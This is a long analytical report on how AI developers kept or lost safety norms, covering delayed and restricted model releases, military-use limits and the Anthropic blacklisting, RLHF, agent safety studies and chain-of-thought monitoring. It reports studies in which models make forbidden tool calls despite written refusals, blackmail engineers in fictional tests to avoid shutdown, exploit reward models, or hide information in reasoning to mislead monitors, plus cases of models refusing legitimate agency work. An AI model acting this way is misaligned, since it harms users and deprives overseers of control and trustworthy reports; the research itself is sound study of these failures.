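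OpenAI accepted that secrecy no longer offered much protection, because determined people could build the model themselves. It waited until November to release the full version, even though other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI wanted to give developers of future powerful models a complete test case. It also recommended better communication between AI organisations, because it had not known before the announcement how soon others would have something similar.

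Others briefly followed its example. GROVER's developers released their model in steps, and Hugging Face kept some of its language models private.

Partners needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which could have limited what outsiders learned, although OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that testers may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral board choose who gets access.

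### Shorter delays from 2020 to 2025

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the weights and letting customers send requests to the model through an online interface. People who download a model's weights can keep them forever, so a developer has to find any serious problem before releasing them. A developer that hosts the model can block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model after release.

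Hosting therefore weakened the safety case for a long delay. It also made delay more expensive, because OpenAI could charge for every request. Control over how people used the model displaced the wait before they could use it.

Some developers still released weights, but attempts to release them gradually could fail quickly. Stability AI put its image generator Stable Diffusion online in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

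Testing time also shrank. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with about six months for GPT-4. In a short testing period, testers can miss abilities that appear only after they learn to use the model well.

Anthropic briefly delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after its safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei told them to take the time they needed. After nearly a week of extra tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that Amodei found the delay "painful" because of market pressure. Anthropic was also finishing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion.

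GPT-2's nine months and Claude's extra week are not directly comparable, since the week was added to testing Anthropic had already planned. But the case shows that by 2025 even a few days' delay could feel like a sacrifice. The norm had not disappeared, though, because Anthropic did wait for the results.

### The restricted releases of 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of offering it to all customers. The model was very good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Giving defenders access first lets them fix those weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. An Anthropic executive, Lord Booth-Smith, later told British MPs that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*.

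OpenAI restricted the use of GPT-6 Astra for hacking, after classifying it as the company's first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It began the release on 3 September with selected organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days.

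OpenAI halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment. He offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI was not racing to the bottom. He had an interest in saying so, but cancelling a finished model is an expensive way to improve a company's image.

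In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage but says the release delay will last six weeks. Six weeks is the length of the separate training delay, and Amodei gave no end date for the hold on releases. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the essay.

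A classifier that was good enough for one model may not be for a more capable one. Suppose 10,000 people ask for dangerous help and the classifier stops 99% of them, so 100 get an answer. If one in 100 of those people could cause serious harm with the old model's answers, the expected number of serious cases is 1. If the new model raises that share to one in ten, the expected number is 10, and the classifier would have to stop 99.9% of the requests to bring it back to 1.

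### Whether developers inherited the norm

Several people were involved in both periods. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2, as Michael Froman noted when introducing him at an event (The Singju Post, 2025). Jack Clark and Amanda Askell worked on the 2019 report before Clark co-founded Anthropic and Askell joined it. They knew from experience that a company could delay a model and survive the criticism.

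It is harder to show that this experience influenced the decisions of 2026. When Amodei describes the origins of his approach in the November essay, he mentions his 2016 safety research and the founding of Anthropic, but not GPT-2.

The methods also differ, because in 2019 OpenAI had no agreed test for whether GPT-2 was safe enough. It released the model gradually and watched for trouble. That August, it planned to release the full version within a few months unless partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason not to. In 2026, the companies restricted their models because they had identified a dangerous ability or a missing safeguard. That reasoning comes from the safety frameworks they had adopted since 2023. The idea of waiting may have come from GPT-2, but the companies largely developed the procedure anew.

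Safety may not have been the only motive. A company short of computing power could offer a new model to a few customers and present the shortage as caution. A shortage could not explain the GPT-2 delay, because people who downloaded the weights would have run the model on their own computers. It is a more plausible explanation for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had to host. It does not explain GPT-6 Astra well, because refusing hacking requests while answering millions of others would save little computing power.

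A company might also hold back its best model so that its own researchers benefit before its rivals do. Anthropic's limits on internal use make this a less likely reason for its November hold, because they reduced that advantage. It is no more likely for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its instructions is also risky for the company's own staff to use.

### How much time withholding buys

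The main limit on holding back a model is that other developers catch up, and some of them publish their weights. The Brown researchers released their version of GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI's announcement, so the last three months of OpenAI's delay protected the public much less than the first six. In his November essay, Amodei estimated that US companies rarely lead Chinese models, many of which have open weights, by more than six to 12 months.

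Suppose a company finishes a model in January and a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model in July. If the company waits two months, the public gets these capabilities in March, with the company's safeguards. If it waits nine months, the public still gets them in July from the rival, without those safeguards. Waiting more than six months achieves almost nothing and leaves customers with the less careful developer.

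A developer has some influence over how long rivals take to catch up. Withholding a model may slow them down, because they can train their own models on a public model's answers. Publishing details of how the model works speeds them up, as OpenAI found when other researchers used its GPT-2 paper to build their own versions.

How much a delay of a few months helps depends on the danger. If defenders use the time to repair software, the repairs still protect people after an open-weight model arrives. Biological weapons are harder to prepare for, because developing vaccines and other defences can take longer than the delay.

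Amodei has asked for laws that go further than voluntary delays. In June 2026, he argued that the release of a model that fails high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A government could order a company to switch off a model it hosts, but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

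## Refusing military work

A developer can also sell a model but forbid some uses of it. In 2018, Google employees pushed the company to give up a military contract and promise not to build AI for weapons. By February 2025, Google had dropped that promise, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had loosened their own rules. Anthropic still prohibited two military uses, and in 2026 the US government blacklisted it after it refused to lift those restrictions.

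### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied image-recognition software, which it said only flagged images for people to review. Many employees feared that the military would use the results to choose targets. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and rule out building warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed the letter by early April 2018. About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen employees resigned.

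On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later, Google published its AI Principles. They ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

This pledge was narrower than what the employees had asked for, because Google said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. But in October 2018, Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

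The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. The protest therefore changed what Google did but did not stop the military from using AI on drone footage.

### Looser policies in 2024 and 2025

Four companies relaxed their rules within 13 months:

| Date | Company | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No use for "military and warfare" | Removed that ban but still forbade customers to develop or use weapons |
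| June 2024 | Anthropic | Same restrictions for governments as for other customers | Let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence |
| November 2024 | Meta | No military use of its Llama models | Exempted US national security agencies and their contractors |
| February 2025 | Google | No weapons or surveillance that violates international norms | Promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights instead |

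OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easier to apply, and that the old ban could have blocked useful work such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. A ban on all military customers also blocks harmless uses, such as summarising maintenance records. But OpenAI soon went further. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to defend against drones.

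Meta and Google both cited national competition. Meta said it wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who announced Google's change, wrote that democracies should lead AI development. Both companies also stood to gain government customers, so their public explanations may be incomplete.

OpenAI and Google replaced specific bans with more general rules (displacement), while Anthropic and Meta kept their bans and added exceptions (layering). Anthropic's exceptions then grew. In 2024, the company still barred agencies from using its models for malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its policy for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

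### Why employees had more power in 2018

Refusing Maven cost Google little. Greene told employees that the contract was worth about $9 million, less than 0.01% of its parent company's 2017 revenue of roughly $111 billion. Leaked emails showed that executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, which would still have been only about 0.2% of that revenue. AI researchers were scarce, so losing a few good ones could easily have cost Google more than losing the contract.

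In July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. If one company refused a task, the department could ask the other three.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A developer that wanted a stricter limit now needed an exception.

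Employees also had less job security. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. This explanation fits ordinary engineers better than leading AI researchers, whom companies were competing harder than ever to hire in 2025.

General-purpose models also made refusal harder. Maven was a separate project that Google could decline. But the same general-purpose model can summarise a report or help plan an attack, so a company that sells one to the military has to restrict particular uses, often without seeing them. Anthropic could not see the department's requests to Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy, so its limits depended entirely on the contract.

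### Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human decision, and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei defended the ban on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

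The first argument may weaken as models become more reliable, while the second may become stronger because more capable models can analyse more information about more people. A limit based on what a model cannot yet do has to be justified again with each new model. At an appeals court hearing in the case in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas said AI would be "totally different" in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

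The dispute came to a head within about a week:

1. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.
2. On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do.
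3. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.
4. On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation.

The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without. Neither resembles the Pentagon's response to Google in 2018, which was just to find other contractors.

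OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei reportedly dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor, so his judgement needs independent support. But unless the department made an exception to Hegseth's January order, OpenAI's contract allows every lawful use. Any protection beyond what the law provides would then have to come from how OpenAI builds and runs the model.

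### The price of refusing

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. Anthropic made this estimate while seeking a court order, but other evidence also suggests that it would lose business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the label, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

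In the two-firm game that illustrated competition, a fine could make firms keep a safety norm, but here the government penalized the firm that kept one. A rival deciding whether to copy Anthropic's limits would have to consider that it could lose other customers as well as a military contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws. Both laws let the department exclude suppliers that might sabotage or tamper with its systems, but they describe the danger differently.

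| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Possible source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Blocks this designation and the wider bans | Lets the department exclude Anthropic from its own contracts |

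In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The administration then removed the designation and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. It considered the financial risk to one company smaller than the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

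In a final ruling in August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the case for the designation, had emailed Amodei the morning after Hegseth signed it to say they were "very close" to a contract. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

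The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

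Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and given them little weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency involved, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation. Given these details, the incidents are weak evidence of sabotage but somewhat better evidence that a model might refuse a task at a bad moment, which was enough under the broader law.

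The third judge in Washington, Karen Henderson, disagreed. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model after delivery, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. This reasoning could affect other leading developers, which also train their models to refuse some requests. If OpenAI's safety layer works by making its model refuse, the department could one day make the same complaint about OpenAI.

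For now, the department can bar Anthropic's products from its contracts, but other federal agencies can use them. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The department set a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic. Earlier that month, officials were close to moving all classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

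On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

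### Employees support a rival

Employees of OpenAI and Google also took Anthropic's side. In March 2026, a group of them filed a brief in the Washington case in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's risks.

Lin cited the California brief as evidence that the penalties discouraged public debate, which was part of what Anthropic had to prove. The Washington court still ruled for the government.

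These employees were trying to influence judges, whereas the Maven protesters had pressured their own managers. A court could protect Anthropic from retaliation, but it had no reason to make OpenAI or Google adopt the same limits. OpenAI had announced its Pentagon deal two weeks before the Washington brief.

### Whether democracies should have these tools

Supporters of military AI argue that rival states will use it whatever American companies decide, so refusal weakens democracies. They add that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

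Michael's objection is strongest for decisions made during an operation. He claimed that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack could not wait for a company to answer. But Anthropic stated its limits in advance and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have removed the danger without a blacklist.

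Amodei agrees with much of the case for military AI. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and he says Anthropic has never objected to a particular military operation. He disagrees with the department about who should set limits when the law has not caught up with the technology.

Suppose the law lets an agency collect a million records about Americans, and one analyst can read 50 a day. Reading them all would take 20,000 working days, or about 80 years, so most records would go unread. If an AI model can read them all in a day, the same law permits far more surveillance than before. This is an example of drift, and a contract that allows every lawful use does not restore the lost protection.

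Legislators could set limits for every supplier at once, which would be better than leaving them to each company's contract. Until they do, a company's own limits may be the only ones, but they work only if the customer cannot easily switch to another supplier.

### The limits that remain

None of the four companies now refuses all military work, and Google's ban on weapons work, which its employees won in 2018, lasted less than seven years. Anthropic has kept two much narrower limits despite serious consequences, which is strong evidence that it meant them.

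Anthropic's limits on military use no longer restrain the department they were written for, because it can exclude Anthropic and buy from its rivals. If those rivals allow all lawful uses, Anthropic's refusal to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance does not stop the department from using other models for these purposes.

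## Training models on human feedback

Training models on human feedback helps a company win customers, unlike refusing military work, which loses it sales. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research in 2017 and became a standard way to build chatbots. Developers have changed their training methods several times since then but still use much of RLHF, so it is the strongest candidate for technical lock-in among the early norms.

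### How RLHF works

It is hard to write a formula for a good answer, but people can often recognise one. RLHF turns their judgements into a training signal in three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The model gives two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Fit a reward model. A second model learns to score answers in a way that predicts which ones people pick.
3. Train against the reward model. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

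The second step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

*P*(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 1 point higher than B, it gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and a 3-point gap gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read, so a small number of human judgements can guide a long training run.

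The reward model's scores are only estimates, and the model being trained may learn to exploit their errors instead of doing what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind worried that AI systems would pursue objectives that did not match people's values. They tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and typically chose between them in three to five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, yet about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

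OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. They called the resulting language model InstructGPT.

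Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. A company could therefore offer a better product that was much cheaper to run.

The safety gains were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, versus 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on tests of bias.

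### What later training methods kept

Later methods replaced different parts of RLHF:

| Method | Comparisons | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written feedback | Kept, but an AI model makes them | Usually kept | Kept |
| Direct preference optimisation | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Training on checkable tasks | Replaced by an automatic check | Dropped | Kept |

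In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, an AI model compares answers using a written list of principles. It is the best-known example of AI-written feedback. Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023) noted that Anthropic talked more about this method than about RLHF but still relied on a model trained with a method similar to RLHF.

Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to adjust the language model directly. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks departs further from the original method, because a program can run code or check a mathematical answer without data on human preferences. Such programs cannot reliably determine whether an answer is tactful or harmful, so developers have added this training to preference training.

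Researchers also still use comparisons to train agents. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a method in which an AI judge, rather than a human rater, compares two attempts at the same task and picks the safer one.

Developers can also change what they teach without abandoning this kind of training. OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse unsafe requests, then switched to "safe-completion" training for GPT-5 Thinking, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The newer approach focuses on whether the answer itself is safe.

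### Whether safety training carries over to agents

Safety training on chat may not prevent an agent from making harmful tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as a command to transfer money or open a patient's records. A chatbot only has to refuse a harmful request in its reply, but an agent must also avoid carrying it out through a tool call.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matching versions of harmful requests, with and without tools. For the requests that a model refused in chat, they counted how often it made an unsafe tool call when given tools.

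| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe tool call when given tools | Same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

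More capable commercial models have the same problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six of them in scenarios from areas such as finance and medicine, collecting 17,420 results. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of the runs designed to elicit them, while the other five models did so in 21–33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. When the models used tools, each of the six avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

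In some runs a model refused in writing and made the forbidden tool call anyway. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of its 266 written refusals. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the written answer after the tool calls had finished, so a model may sometimes have opened the records first and then declined to share them. That would still be unauthorised access, though less serious than a leak.

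Training a model to be a better agent can weaken its refusals, even when the training data is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), Hahm, Min and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary web tasks. Its success rate on such tasks rose from 2% to 22%, but the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from 24% to 62%, and its refusals fell from 32% to 8%.

These experiments do not isolate RLHF, because developers combine several kinds of safety training. Anthropic's researchers could examine their company's training more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, most of which had been chat-based RLHF without tools. That training had been enough when people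 mainly used the models for chat.

This is a case of drift, since the same training gave less protection once people used the models as agents. The reward model had the same weakness. Using it to select good examples of agent behaviour for training gave worse results than using an AI judge.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Chat training can therefore improve how models behave as agents, depending on what the chats contain.

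Other researchers have had mixed results with chat-only training. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that training three models to refuse in text reduced their harmful tool use by 20 to 62 percentage points, but the same training did not work reliably on other models. Each result came from a single training run.

Training on agent tasks is a more direct remedy. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, trained three small models on examples of harmful and harmless tool use. The models' refusal rates on harmful agent tasks rose from 0–53% to 80–89%. They also refused harmless tasks more often, up to 12.5%.

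Neither approach has solved the problem. In a follow-up from Anthropic, researchers still found concerning behaviour when they put models in new simulated workplaces.

### Why the method persisted

Companies had a commercial reason to keep RLHF from the start, because customers could see that the answers were better. Interconnects reported in October 2023 that even previously sceptical companies, such as Cohere, were trying hard to hire engineers who could build it.

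Wider use then led to tools and services that made the method easier to keep using. Hugging Face maintains a free software library for preference training, and companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI sell human ratings. Engineers who learned the method at one developer could also take their skills to another, and in Arthur's model this kind of shared know-how produces lock-in.

Infrastructure also makes it easier to adapt a method than to replace it. Kutasov and colleagues took Anthropic's existing chat exercises, left the users' requests unchanged, and added descriptions of tools that the model did not need. Mixing the modified exercises into the training made the model improve faster on the agent tests.

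But existing infrastructure did not preserve every part of RLHF. Developers had paid for networks of human raters, yet they replaced many of the raters' judgements with AI feedback once it was good enough. The software and staff were easier to keep because they could work with either human or AI feedback.

### Interpretability tools that did not carry over

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, shows how much infrastructure can help a less useful method. Researchers built some of the field's early tools for image models. In feature visualisation, which Google researchers popularised in 2017, a program gradually changes an image until it strongly activates one part of the model. The final image suggests what that part responds to. Text is harder to change gradually, because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "car". Researchers still use the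 technique on image models, but those who study language models mostly rely on other tools.

One of those tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could understand.

Researchers had good infrastructure for working with sparse autoencoders. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two language models. Most researchers outside industry could not have afforded to train so many.

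In 2025, several of the same people reported disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways the detector had not seen before. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, was almost perfect. A detector that used one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even its training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it still did clearly worse than the probe on new disguises.

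The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept using them for tasks such as finding flaws in datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could achieve similar results even on that task. Later evidence has not been much better. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

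Linear probes need far less infrastructure and have lasted better, which suggests that usefulness matters more than infrastructure. Infrastructure can help a method survive a change in technology if the method still works, but Google DeepMind moved on despite it when a tool that needed fewer resources did better.

Models' tendency to refuse unsafe requests in chat may carry over only partly to tool use. Earlier research found that refusals in chat depend largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Gupta and colleagues found that a weakening of this pattern helped predict unsafe tool calls in all five of their models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of those calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

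### Whether early RLHF work helped safety

The commercial value that helped RLHF last has also led some people to question whether safety researchers should have developed it. If RLHF made chatbots successful, it may have brought more money into AI and left less time to solve harder safety problems.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. He saw RLHF as a basic solution that would let researchers move on to harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. He did not claim that all progress on RLHF was progress on safety.

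Readers disagreed about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had accelerated AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter thought that ChatGPT could plausibly have led to $10 billion of investment. The commenter guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make ChatGPT's share 2–5%. Neither the $10 billion nor the 2–5% measures the effect of RLHF alone, because ChatGPT also had a much stronger underlying model than earlier chatbots.

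A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum's copy of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that the team behind ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have built something as good as RLHF without safety researchers. The commenter was more persuaded by the criticism that most of the research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well with GPT-3. If so, developing the method early gained safety researchers less time than they had hoped.

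About 73% of the time, raters preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to a model that had only imitated the contractors' examples. This suggests that a company without RLHF could have sold a worse chatbot, but would have had a strong reason to look for something better. Early safety work probably brought RLHF forward by some years. If so, it mainly made RLHF's safety benefits and effect on investment arrive sooner, rather than making a lasting difference.

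## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

Developers kept RLHF through several changes in training because they could adapt it. A newer safety norm, keeping a model's written reasoning readable, is harder to adapt because it depends on models that reason in words. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, leading developers have sold reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Overseers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, so developers try not to train models to make it look good. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both done so by accident, and OpenAI had released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors'.

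### Why models write out their reasoning

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer passes its result to the next, and after the last layer the model writes a token, which is a word or part of a word. Information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written text, which the model reads again before it produces the next token.

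Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can do one step of reasoning. The model can solve a 60-step problem without writing anything except the answer. A problem with 1,000 steps that must be done in order takes at least ten passes through its layers, so the model has to write down some of its working.

Models can't do some reasoning without writing it down, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the necessity to think out loud. They also tend to write down reasoning they could have done silently, but training can change this tendency. People can usually follow the text because models first learn language from human writing and continue to use words in much the same way.

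A model can also be more candid in its reasoning than in its answer, because developers usually train it to reason by rewarding a correct final answer, whatever it wrote beforehand. It gets no reward for making its reasoning look harmless, so it may write down an intention that it would have learned to keep out of its answer.

But the text is an incomplete record of what produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can mislead a reader:

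- The model settles on an answer first, then writes a plausible justification for it.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't reflect that computation.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words, so the text looks innocent.

Researchers have separate tests for each problem, and no single test catches all three.

### Monitoring and the rule behind it

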